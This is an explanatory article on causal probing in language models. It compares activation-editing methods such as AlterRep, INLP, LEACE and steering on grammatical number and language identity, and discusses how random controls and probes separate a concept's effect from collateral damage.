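This edit is the smallest that gives the desired prediction, because any movement at a right angle to β would make it longer without affecting ŷ. With β₀ = 0.5, β = (0.3, 0.4) and z = (−1, 0.5), the prediction is 0.4. To raise it to 0.9, the edit adds (0.6, 0.8) to z, giving (−0.4, 1.3). For variables that lie between 0 and 1, such as verb bias, the method does the same calculation on a transformed scale.

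The regression's constant makes the reference point explicit. Shifting every activation so that the regression predicts the same target value is equivalent to removal about a point where it already predicts that value. Changing each prediction from y to 1 − y reflects the predictions about 0.5.

The experiment covered 22 verbs and three Llama models. Zhou and colleagues recorded activations at the verb after several example sentences with the same verb and structure, and averaged them into what they call a steering vector. Adding this vector at the verb of a new sentence made the model favour the structure in the examples, from the middle layers onwards. The preference for "a book to her" was stronger when the example verb favoured that form.

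They then edited the verb bias in the steering vectors. Replacing each verb's bias b with 1 − b reversed the relation, so verbs that had raised the preference most now raised it least. Giving all the verbs the same extreme bias almost eliminated the differences between them. A general loss of performance would not easily produce these reversed and flattened slopes. However, because the researchers added the edited vectors to the model, the results show that later layers respond to verb bias in a graded way, but not that the model relies on this direction when it reads a sentence normally.

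Zhou and colleagues note that the method could miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly. They compressed the activations partly because their 2,200 steering vectors had only 22 distinct bias values, so a regression on all 5,120 dimensions could have overfit the sample.

### What each edit keeps

The last column of the table shows where each edit would move the singular activation at 1.5 to make it plural. The example assumes that singular activations average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and plural activations average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.

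| Edit | What it preserves | What it assumes | Result for 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection about the midpoint | Distances between activations | The classes are mirror images | 4.5 |
| Affine edit to the plural mean | Everything outside the concept subspace | One value can stand for the whole class | 5 |
| AlterRep about the origin, scale 1 | The nullspace part and the size of each concept component | The origin separates the classes along every direction | 1.5 |
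| MUtE | Relative position within the class | Separate categories, an accurate classifier, and counterparts that differ mainly by a shift | 6 |
| Regression edit to a target of 5 | Everything at a right angle to the regression direction | The variable changes linearly along one direction | 5 |

The right result depends on why activations vary within a class. If 1.5 is above the singular average because the sentence marks its subject less clearly as singular, the counterpart should be a less clear plural, such as the 4.5 that reflection gives. If it is above average because of something unrelated that raises both classes, such as the word's position in the sentence, the counterpart should also be above average for its class. MUtE keeps it above the plural average, whereas reflection puts it below.

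## A worked case: grammar in BERT and language identity in newer models

Hao and Linzen's 2023 experiment on subject number required most of the choices described so far. They predicted that reversing a few number components would make BERT conjugate verbs for the wrong number. They took sentences from the AlterRep study, each with a relative clause between the subject and the main verb, and masked the main verb. In each of five trials, they took a new, balanced sample of 4,000 hidden activations at the subject and used INLP to learn orthogonal directions for number.

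They tried subspaces of k = 2, 4 and 8 directions and strengths of α = 2, 3 and 5. They edited one layer at a time, either at every token position or only at the subject, and recorded whether BERT gave more probability to "is" or to "are". The pattern was the same at every setting. The effect was largest with k = 8 and α = 5, and the figures below use those values.

BERT conjugated 91.7% of the verbs correctly before the edit. After an edit to all positions at layer 8, it conjugated 84.6% of them incorrectly. General damage to the model is very unlikely to cause so many wrong answers. Hao and Linzen got similar results from 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting weights, so the encoding is not specific to one training run.

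### How positions and layers change the answer

The same method gave very different results depending on where the researchers learned the directions and where they applied them. In the table, a "second cue" is an embedded verb that agrees with the subject.

| Directions learned at | Layer edited | Positions edited | Sentences | Correct answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | All | All | 15.4% |
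| Subject | 8 | Subject | All | 57.5% |
| Subject | 0–6 | Subject | No second cue | Near 0% |
| Subject | Any | Subject, or subject and embedded verb | Second cue | No change |
| Subject | 10–12 | All, or subject | All | No change |
| Main verb | 12 | Masked verb | All | 7.6% |

"The author that admires the teachers is happy" has a second cue, "admires", while "The author that the teachers admire is happy" has none.

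The 57.5% figure is probably the average of two groups of sentences that behaved differently. Without a second cue, BERT relies on the subject position until about layer 9, so a subject-only edit at layer 8 should reverse most of those answers. With a second cue, the edit has no effect. If the edit brought the first group down to 5% and left the second at 91.7%, a test set in which 60% of sentences had a second cue would average about 57%. That average alone would look like erasure, although the edit would have reversed number in some sentences and done nothing in others.

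Editing the embedded verb together with the subject did not help. Hao and Linzen conclude that a second cue causes BERT to distribute number over several positions. This is probably right by layer 8, because editing every position along the same directions reversed most answers. Another possible explanation for the earliest layers is that the edit left the number of "admires" intact. The directions came from subjects, which are nouns, and Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number along different directions in nouns and verbs.

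Neither edit changed accuracy in layers 10 to 12. Hao and Linzen suspected that INLP could not find the relevant directions in activations from the subject, so they learned new directions at the main verb and edited the masked verb. This brought accuracy at layer 12 down to 7.6%. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the first edits that BERT's last layers do not use a linear encoding of number.

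The earlier edit to all positions included the masked verb and still failed, so editing the right position is not enough if the directions come from the wrong one. The change of position also makes sense because BERT predicts the word from the final activation at the masked token, so grammatical number must reach that token before the last layer. Lasri and colleagues' probes suggest that masked verbs acquire number during the first seven layers.

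### Side effects and the singular default

Editing every position also changes words that have no grammatical number. Hao and Linzen therefore edited only words other than nouns and verbs, and measured how well BERT could still predict them using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Editing along the number subspace did not change perplexity, while editing along a random 8-dimensional subspace multiplied it by 52.8 on average.

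The comparison supports the claim that the number subspace is selective, but the two edits may have differed greatly in size. A random 8-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions contains on average about 1% of an activation's squared length, or about 10% of its length. An edit of strength 5 therefore moves the activation by roughly half its length. If words such as "that" have only small components in the number subspace, an edit of the same strength there barely moves their activations. The test also excludes nouns and verbs, so it can't show whether the subspace carries other information about the words that matter most for agreement.

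The experiment also assumes that reversing the sign of a number component gives the opposite number. More recent work suggests that some models treat singular as the default and mark only plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of features from a large dictionary. In the three models' word embeddings, only one of the noun-token features that affected the choice of verb was stronger for singular nouns, and the rest were stronger for plural nouns.

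They also swapped a feature's value between matching singular and plural sentences. In Gemma, on sentences with relative clauses, giving a plural noun the singular value of the main number feature closed 56% of the gap in verb preference between the two sentences, while the opposite swap closed 26%. Pythia showed a similar imbalance, but in Llama the plural-to-singular swap closed 46% of the gap and the singular-to-plural swap closed 69%.

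If a model gives plural nouns a large positive component along a direction and leaves singular nouns near 0, reflection about the origin makes every noun count as singular. Reflecting about the midpoint between the classes would avoid this. BERT cannot encode number this way in the directions Hao and Linzen edited, because the near-zero accuracy after reflection requires both singular and plural subjects to switch.

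### AlterRep's test of relative clauses

Two years earlier, Ravfogel and colleagues had run a related experiment with smaller effects, in which the concept was whether a word is inside a relative clause. They learned a separate 8-dimensional subspace for each of five clause types from sets of 4,800 generated sentences. They used the same words inside and outside clauses so that the concept could not be identified from particular words. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

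They then edited the masked verb's activation, either towards "inside the clause" (a positive edit) or towards "outside the clause" (a negative edit). The masked verb was always outside the clause in the test sentences. They measured the probability of error, which is the wrong verb form's share of the combined probability BERT gave to "is" and "are".

We can make three predictions based on English grammar. If the two nouns differ in number, as in "The officers that love the skater ___ nice", a positive edit should increase errors and a negative edit should reduce them. If the nouns match, or there is no relative clause, neither edit should change the error rate. If BERT has a general representation of relative clauses, directions learned from one clause type should also work on the others.

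The first prediction held in part, and only in layers 5 to 8 of BERT's twelve. The positive edit raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The negative edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped. There was little room for improvement, since the initial probability of error was only 8%. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the negative edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and corrected as many as 30% of the answers.

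As predicted, the edits had no significant effect on sentences with matching nouns or without relative clauses. Directions learned from other clause types changed errors in the same way as directions from the matching type, but less strongly. Ravfogel and colleagues take this to mean that BERT has a partly shared representation of clause boundaries along with representations specific to each type. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) also finds evidence of shared structure across seven constructions, including relative clauses, questions and clefts.

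Random 8-dimensional subspaces sometimes produced small changes, but these did not follow the predicted pattern. Probes could tell whether a word was inside a clause with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the embeddings, including those where the edits had no effect.

The middle layers also mattered in other BERT models. In the 24-layer version, edits worked in layers 12 to 17. Three smaller models, with four or eight layers, each had one or two layers where positive edits increased errors and negative edits did not, as predicted. The smallest model, with two layers, had none. Editing random subspaces also disturbed the small models more, so their results are harder to attribute to clause boundaries.

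### Why the effects differ in size

The settings of the two edits don't explain why number had a much larger effect. Both experiments used BERT, eight INLP directions and related sentences. When AlterRep flipped a component, it multiplied that component by −4, as Hao and Linzen did.

Hao and Linzen attribute the difference to the concepts. In their view, a linear encoding of number fully determines conjugation, whereas the linear encodings in earlier experiments were only a small part of what drove the model's behaviour. The rest might be non-linear. Their explanation is possible, but the experiments also differed in other ways that could produce the same gap.

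One difference is how directly the concept determines the answer. The subject's number directly determines the verb form, while a clause boundary only helps identify which noun the verb should agree with. Even a perfect edit to the boundary can change the verb only if BERT has not yet identified that noun or can still revise its choice. By layer 7, the masked verb already has most of its number information, which may be why later edits had no effect.

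The other difference is how many positions were edited. Ravfogel and colleagues changed only the activation at the masked verb. The words in the relative clause still carried information about its boundaries, and attention could copy this back to the verb in the next layer. Hao and Linzen had the same problem when they edited only the subject in sentences with a second cue. Their strongest result at layer 8 came from editing every position, which Ravfogel and colleagues did not try with AlterRep. Editing clause boundaries at all positions would show how much of the gap comes from the concept itself.

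The claim that a linear encoding "determines" conjugation also needs qualifying, because Hao and Linzen tested sentences built from a uniform template. They acknowledge that word associations or the wider context might influence conjugation in ordinary text.

### Agreement in models that predict the next word

BERT fills in masked words, while most newer models predict the next word from the last token's activation. That activation therefore corresponds to the one at BERT's masked verb. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a grammatical number direction in the last token's activation in six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion.

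The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The key to the cabinets", in which the second noun always differed in number from the subject. Schiffman searched for directions along which the activations varied and along which a change would shift the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In every model, a single direction dominated and was closely aligned with the difference in means (average cosine 0.92).

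The strongest effects came from late layers, such as layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and the last layer in Gemma 2 9B. The measure was AUC, here the probability that a random plural prompt produced a stronger preference for plural verbs than a random singular prompt did. Reflection lowered it from 0.81–0.93 to 0.02–0.09, an almost complete reversal. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reflection lowered one model's probability for "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised its probability for "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

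Removal also brought AUC well below chance, to between 0.10 and 0.24. The distracting noun is a likely reason. If removal takes away the subject's number but leaves a trace of the distracting noun's number, that trace always favours the wrong verb in these prompts, so removal can look like reversal. Prompts in which the two nouns vary independently in number avoid this problem, and Schiffman used them for some further tests.

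The choice of direction and the location of the edit limit what the result shows. Schiffman selected a direction partly because the verb preference depended on it, and edited it shortly before the model produced its output. This is good evidence that the last layers read the verb's number from one direction, but it shows little about how the model identified the subject.

Schiffman also applied reflection while the models generated longer texts, using just enough strength at each word to reverse the preference between the four verb forms. Errors with those forms are therefore unsurprising. But LLaMA also changed "artificial intelligence has" to "artificial intelligence have", although "has" and "have" were not used to choose the direction, which suggests that the direction represents grammatical number more generally.

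### From number to language

Language identity allows a similar test with a more visible result, because a successful edit changes the language a model writes in. In *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023) applied AlterRep to the last layer of mBERT and XLM-R, two masked-word models that each cover at least 100 languages. They paired English with Korean, Hindi, Spanish or Finnish, and pushed the activation of a masked word towards the other language.

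The edit made words in the target language more probable and words in the original language less probable. In both models, at least 92% of these changes went in the predicted direction. Words from a third language, used as a control, changed less systematically. But the edit did not translate the missing word. In one English sentence, the most likely words were originally "friend", "house" and "dream". After the edit towards Spanish, they included "la", "del" and "más", which are common Spanish words but not translations.

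Reducing the language classifier to chance took about 32 rounds of INLP in XLM-R and ruined the model's ability to predict words. Srinivasan and colleagues stopped after 4 rounds in their main experiment, so some language information remained. That would be a serious flaw in a removal test, but it matters less for reversal, which only has to reverse enough of the concept to change the prediction.

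In August 2026, Srivastav's *Steering the Language Axis* extended the test to seven text-generating models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Srivastav used thousands of parallel sentences to find the main directions of variation at each layer and chose the one that best separated two languages. The experiments covered English, Chinese and Spanish in pairs.

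The removal test was a centred ablation, meaning nullspace projection about the data mean. Given Chinese prompts, Qwen 3.5 2B normally wrote answers with 89.0% Chinese characters. Removing the language direction in early or middle layers barely changed this share, but removing it at layer 24, the last layer, lowered it to 17.6%.

Removing the direction mostly switched the language instead of leaving an even mixture. Srivastav suggests that the model then defaults to English, much as some models default to the singular. All the prompts in this test were Chinese, so defaulting to English would look the same as reversing the language. English prompts would help distinguish the two, because the model would answer in English if it were defaulting and in Chinese if it were reversing. The measure also counts only Chinese characters, so a low share does not by itself show that the answers were fluent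 English.

The second intervention was steering, which adds a multiple of the average gap between the languages to each activation. At layer 18 of the same model, adding five times the gap raised the Chinese share of answers to English prompts from almost zero to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the Chinese share to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for the random vector.

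These controls show that the size of the disturbance alone did not cause the change of language. In other tests, though, some models, especially the larger Qwen ones, also drifted noticeably towards English when Srivastav moved Chinese activations in random directions. Part of the apparent effect of steering towards English may therefore be a general tendency to switch to English when activations are disturbed.

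That would also fit Srivastav's finding that steering towards English succeeded more often than steering away from it. This held in all eight combinations of model and language pair involving English for which Srivastav compared the two directions. In Qwen 3.5 9B, 82.5% of outputs steered from Chinese to English were successful and not overly repetitive, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish.

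The best layers for steering also varied with the languages and the direction. In Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. From Spanish to English, the middle layers worked best. An experimenter who tested only one layer could therefore find a strong effect for one pair of languages and almost none for another. Hao and Linzen could have had a similar problem if they had tested only BERT's upper layers.

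Strong steering in late layers often reduced the text to repetition. This happened in all 20 combinations of model and steering direction that Srivastav tested at every layer, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the model. Text can therefore contain a high share of the target language and still be useless.

Without steering, Qwen 3.5 2B answered 92.0% of 200 school science questions correctly. Moderate steering towards Chinese made it reason in Chinese on 98.0% of the questions and lowered its accuracy to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Under strong steering, every response contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

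Removing this one direction had little effect in most layers, and the models may encode language in other directions too, so Srivastav does not conclude that they need it to represent language. Steering along the direction can control the output, but the ablation at layer 24 gives more limited evidence that one model normally relies on it.

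## Controls that separate the concept from the damage

A drop in accuracy after removing a concept is ambiguous, because editing activations can harm a model's predictions even if the model never used the concept. Elazar and colleagues included two controls for this in amnesic probing. One removes random directions instead of the concept's, and the other gives the true labels back to the model.

### The steps of amnesic probing

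Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. The test runs as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations and check that it beats always guessing the most common part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that carry part of speech.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and check that it no longer beats guessing.
4. Let BERT finish its computation and measure how its predictions change.
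5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and measure the change again.
6. Attach the true part of speech to each activation from step 2, retrain the layer that predicts words, and check whether accuracy returns.

Elazar and colleagues measured changes in BERT's behaviour by word-prediction accuracy and by KL divergence, which is how far its probabilities for all words moved. Accuracy fell from 94% to 62% when they projected out 264 directions for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. When they removed 264 random directions instead, accuracy was 89.65%. For named entities, such as people and places, accuracy was 83.14% after they removed the entity directions and 92.56% after they removed random ones. In both cases, most of the drop depended on which directions they removed.

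The labels were restored by giving each part of speech its own vector of 32 numbers, which was adjusted during retraining. Accuracy rose to 97.26%, higher than before the edit. Attaching labels to unedited activations and retraining also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the benchmark for full restoration is about 97% to 98%. Restoring dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, returned accuracy only to 73.78%, so the edit must have removed other information too.

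Successful restoration is weaker evidence than failed restoration. Retraining can hide unrelated damage because it lets the output layer make new use of the information that remains after the edit. The labels can also supply information that BERT never had, since it normally has to predict a masked word's part of speech. When the word was masked, removing part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, and restoring the labels raised it to 66.49%, higher than before the edit. Retraining on the edited activations without the labels would show how much of the recovery comes from retraining alone.

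Removing part-of-speech information from BERT lowered its accuracy much more on determiners and conjunctions than on nouns. With the word masked, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Removing random directions instead left accuracy at 84% on determiners and 73% on conjunctions.

After the edit, BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and" or "say" for "of". A model that has lost part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake. Elazar and colleagues ran a part-of-speech tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger labelled 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the edit and 3,982 after it.

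### INLP, mean projection and LEACE on BERT

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer ran the whole procedure with three removal methods. They edited the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction step, with the word visible in the input. The last three columns give word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which is 94.12% for unedited BERT.

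| Concept | Method | Directions | Concept removed | Random directions removed | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 87.06 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 96.75 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 96.58 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 92.23 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 96.81 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 96.83 |
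| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 96.56 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 96.80 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 96.79 |

Mean projection and LEACE did more harm than their random controls for every concept. INLP did so only for coarse part of speech, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the method can't establish a causal link for the other two concepts.

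That conclusion is right, but the comparison was unequal. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions span the entire space, and projecting them out turns every activation into the zero vector. BERT then predicts the same word at every position, which almost certainly explains the 4.67% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues reported the same accuracy in their masked experiment after removing 820 directions for dependency labels, with both INLP and the random control.

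INLP's 779 directions span less of the space because many of them are combinations of others. After the edit, the test activations still varied in about 110 dimensions, compared with 739 before it. For fine part of speech, INLP's 765 directions left about 122 dimensions, while 765 independent random ones leave only 3. (These counts are approximate. By the same measure, mean projection added 17 dimensions for coarse part of speech, which no projection can do.)

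A fairer control would remove as many dimensions as INLP removed. Even then, the test would provide little evidence about dependency labels, because an edit that discards more than 600 dimensions will disrupt nearly anything BERT does.

The mismatch may also explain a failed replication. In the original study, INLP removed 585 directions for fine part of speech. Accuracy fell to 12.31%, compared with 56.47% for the random control, so the concept appeared to matter. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' run removed 180 more directions, which left almost none of the representation in the control. They attribute the difference to random factors in INLP's training, which changed how many rounds it needed.

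Smaller edits separate the concept from the damage more clearly. Removing fine part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy by 23.2 points, while its control lowered it by 0.1. For dependency labels, mean projection lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and LEACE by 7.3. Both methods make the class means equal, so about half of the drop under mean projection probably has some other cause. The pattern was the same with masked words, where removing dependency labels lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 44.61% with mean projection and to 48.20% with LEACE, while the controls stayed above 56%. All these figures come from single runs.

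The restoration test distinguishes the methods less well. For coarse part of speech, restored accuracy was 96.56% after INLP and 96.80% after mean projection, although INLP had removed 20 times as many directions. The test detects severe damage, as with dependency labels under INLP, but can miss moderate damage.

### What a random control should match

A control should have the same rank as the concept edit, meaning it removes the same number of independent dimensions. The number of directions can overstate the rank, as it did for INLP. Averaging over several random subspaces also helps, since a single one may happen to include an important direction. Belrose and colleagues drew a new subspace for each batch of text in the *LEACE* experiments that edited every layer of a model.

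Two edits of equal rank can move activations by very different amounts. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine between original and edited activations, which for an orthogonal projection equals the edited length divided by the original length. The cosine averaged 0.83 when mean projection removed dependency labels, so the edit removed about 31% of the squared length. Removing 41 random directions gave an average of 0.97, a loss of about 6%, which is close to the 5% expected from removing 41 of 768 dimensions. Mean projection therefore moved the activations more than twice as far as its control.

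In the same study, removing 240 random directions (the control for INLP on coarse part of speech) also gave a cosine of 0.83, but it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 14.6 for mean projection on dependency labels. The distance moved therefore explains only a small part of the effect of mean projection.

LEACE's result for coarse part of speech is less certain. LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, the same drop as removing 240 random directions. That control is harsher than necessary, since it removes 20 times as many directions as LEACE and changes the activations more. The effect may still be real, but the experiment lacks a control that matches LEACE's edit in both rank and size.

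A mismatch in size between the random edits and the targeted edits can also make the targeted edits look less harmful than they are. In Hao and Linzen's perplexity test, for example, the random edits may have moved word representations much further than the edits to grammatical number did.

Variance matters because activations can have a large component along a direction that carries little information. Suppose every activation has a component of about 10 along u, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while components along v average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Removing u moves the activations further, but it mostly subtracts the same vector from all of them. Removing v erases much larger differences between sentences. If the concept direction resembles v, a direction like u is too weak a control, even when the two edits move activations equally far.

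The experimenter can get closer to the right variance by shuffling the labels and recomputing the difference in means. The shuffled classes differ only by chance, and chance differences tend to be largest where the activations vary most. After many shuffles, the experimenter can choose the directions whose variance is closest to that of the concept direction. If no exact match exists, for example because the activations vary more along the concept direction than along any other, it is better to report several controls that each match a different quantity.

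### Checking the layers after the edit

A model can rebuild a concept after an experimenter removes it. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained probes on all the later layers. When the word was visible and the edit was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. After edits in the upper layers, they scored 17 to 46 points lower. INLP doesn't remove non-linear information, and later layers can make that information linearly readable again. Attention can also bring in clues from other words.

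The probe in step 3 therefore needs repeating at later layers, especially when the edit has no effect on behaviour. Probe accuracy at those layers also depends on whether the word is in BERT's input. When the word was masked, removing part-of-speech information at layer 2 kept probe accuracy between 33% and 42% in all later layers.

Belrose and colleagues reran amnesic probing on BERT with visible words, removing part of speech (18 categories) from one layer at a time. LEACE lowered the rank by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360, yet a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. With LEACE, accuracy and loss changed only mildly until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

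Their random control removed 18 dimensions, which suits LEACE but is far too few for INLP. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP, but they subtracted the effect of removing the same number of random directions at each layer. Their largest effect for visible words, 41 points, was also at layer 11. A matched control may therefore be enough to correct INLP's misleading peak, although the two studies used different sets of categories.

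The peak at layer 11 may partly reflect how few layers remain in which BERT can rebuild the erased information. BERT could depend on part of speech just as heavily at layer 4, but it has eight more layers after that to rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues address this problem by erasing the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, and only then compute the activations used to fit the next layer. Fitting every layer on the unedited model could leave some of the concept behind, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

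### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Experimenters can also score an edit before looking at its effect on behaviour. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target concept, and selectivity measures how well it preserved everything else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) estimates both with validation probes trained on different data from the probes used to make the edits.

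For a reversal from singular to plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" after the edit. For removal of a two-valued concept, the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5. If p is its probability for one value, then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Selectivity uses a probe for another concept. If that probe's probability changes from q to q′, then

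selectivity = 1 − |q′ − q| / m

where m is the largest change possible from q. Suppose a reversal brings the probability of "plural" to 0.9 but also lowers the probability that a nearby noun is plural from 0.8 to 0.6. Completeness is 0.9 and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two into reliability, their harmonic mean, which is 0.82 here. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

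The test used BERT and Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the masked verb, "keys". The table shows the results at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, a gradient-based method, changes the activation until a small neural network predicts the opposite number from it.

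| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, while gradient-based methods did better in layers 1 to 9. The more reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer, and Canby and colleagues suggest that concept removal may not be an effective approach to causal probing.

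This verdict may be too harsh. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP, so INLP's low completeness doesn't mean that it found the wrong directions. Canby and colleagues themselves suggest that completeness may be low because the validation probes weren't trained on activations like the ones that removal produces, since no English sentence has a subject without number.

Completeness can also be low after a probe has lost the information it used. Suppose a linear probe has b = 2, and removal sets w·h to zero for every activation. The probe then always gives "singular" a probability of 0.88, so it can no longer distinguish singular from plural, yet completeness is only 0.24. A retrained probe would show whether any information remains.

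A frozen validation probe is still useful because the model's later layers are also frozen and, like the probe, may treat every edited activation as singular. An experimenter should therefore use a retrained probe to check for remaining information and a frozen one to check whether the edit has pushed activations towards one side of its decision boundary.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, avoid validation probes and use the language model's own word probabilities. They split each activation into its concept part and its nullspace part, and measure how much each part reveals about the next word. Their four scores are shares of the information in the full activation, and 1 is the ideal value:

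- Erasure is the share of information about the concept that is missing from the nullspace part.
- Encapsulation is the share of that information in the concept part alone.
- Containment is high when the concept part reveals little else about the next word.
- Stability is the share of other information about the next word that the nullspace part keeps.

Erasure and encapsulation correspond roughly to completeness, while containment and stability correspond to selectivity.

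Correlations complicate these measurements. Suppose a model only ever uses "goes" and "walk", never "go" or "walks". The verb then reveals the number, so removing all information about number would also require erasing the difference between going and walking. Guerner and colleagues solve this by pairing the nullspace part of one activation with concept parts drawn at random from others. An activation about walking then produces "walks" or "walk" depending on the concept part it receives. Its nullspace part no longer predicts number, so the correct subspace gets a perfect score for erasure.

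LEACE found a single direction for verb number in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. Removing it left roughly a quarter of the number information behind (erasure was 0.78 and 0.76) but did little harm (stability was about 1 in both models). Encapsulation was 0.52 and 0.55. Across all the concepts tested, including grammatical gender in French and opinions in restaurant reviews, the averages were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability.

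Editing activations along an imperfect concept direction can still reverse a model's behaviour. Guerner and colleagues chose a grammatical number, singular or plural, and replaced the concept part of an activation with the concept part of an activation that had that number. Both models then picked the verb form of the chosen number almost as reliably as they had picked the correct form before the edit. The same edit failed for French gender, where erasure was 0.57 and encapsulation only 0.34.

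An edit can score high without being a valid causal test. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the measures of Canby and colleagues to Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. Their method scored higher on reliability than earlier ones, including AlterRep. It needs no probe because it moves the activation in whatever direction raises the score of "are" relative to "is".

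At the last layer, that direction is the difference between the output weights of the two words, so adding it makes "are" more likely no matter how the model normally chooses its verbs. Khorasani and colleagues' method is useful for controlling a model's output, but a changed verb is not evidence that the model uses grammatical number. To get such evidence, the experimenter has to choose the direction without using the answer that the test will measure.

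### Testing whether an edit stays local

Probes can only check for concepts the experimenter thought to label. Another control is to apply the same edit to inputs it should not affect. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used this control with categories such as countries, professions and kinds of animal. To make a model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted a direction for "part of France" and added one for "part of Germany". They counted the edit as successful if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

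In Llama 3.1 8B, their method succeeded in 56% of cases, while random changes of the same length succeeded in 0.14%. This control shows that the direction of the change matters, but not that the edit is specific to France and Germany.

The locality test applied each edit to an input from a third category at the same level, such as a Japanese city for the edit from France to Germany. It used only inputs that the model had originally answered correctly and counted how many the model got wrong after the edit.

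| Source of the directions | Successful edits | Unrelated answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sakata and colleagues' method | 56% | 21% |
| Linear classifier | 35% | 19% |
| Average activation of each category | 16% | 6% |

The weakest edit had the fewest side effects, so an experimenter should report both how many intended answers changed and how many unrelated ones did. The method of Sakata and colleagues changed far more of the intended answers than the classifier did, with slightly more side effects. But it spoiled about one in five unrelated answers, so the directions affect more than the two categories they are named after.

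A similar test for grammatical number could use past-tense verbs other than "be". Reversing the subject's number should leave the model's choice among them largely unchanged.

Sakata and colleagues also tested facts that follow from the edited one. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should also place it in Western Europe and in Europe. If it moves Tokyo to China, the answers "Eastern Asia" and "Asia" should stay the same. For locations, Llama 3.1 8B kept the broader answers in 85% of the cases where they should not have changed. When every level should have changed, 30% of country answers, 56% of region answers and 63% of continent answers did. The edit may therefore shift broad geography more reliably than it replaces one country with another.

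### Signs that a test has failed

- A new probe still reads the concept at the edited layer. Removal was incomplete, so unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the model ignores the concept.
- The concept is unreadable at the edited layer but readable later. The model has probably rebuilt it, and editing more layers or positions may prevent this.
- Random directions do as much harm as the concept directions. Either the edit is too large or the model does not depend on what it removed. A smaller edit can help to decide which.
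- Accuracy stays low after the experimenter restores the labels. The edit removed other information that the model needs.
- Mean projection has a much larger effect than LEACE. Part of the effect is probably collateral damage.
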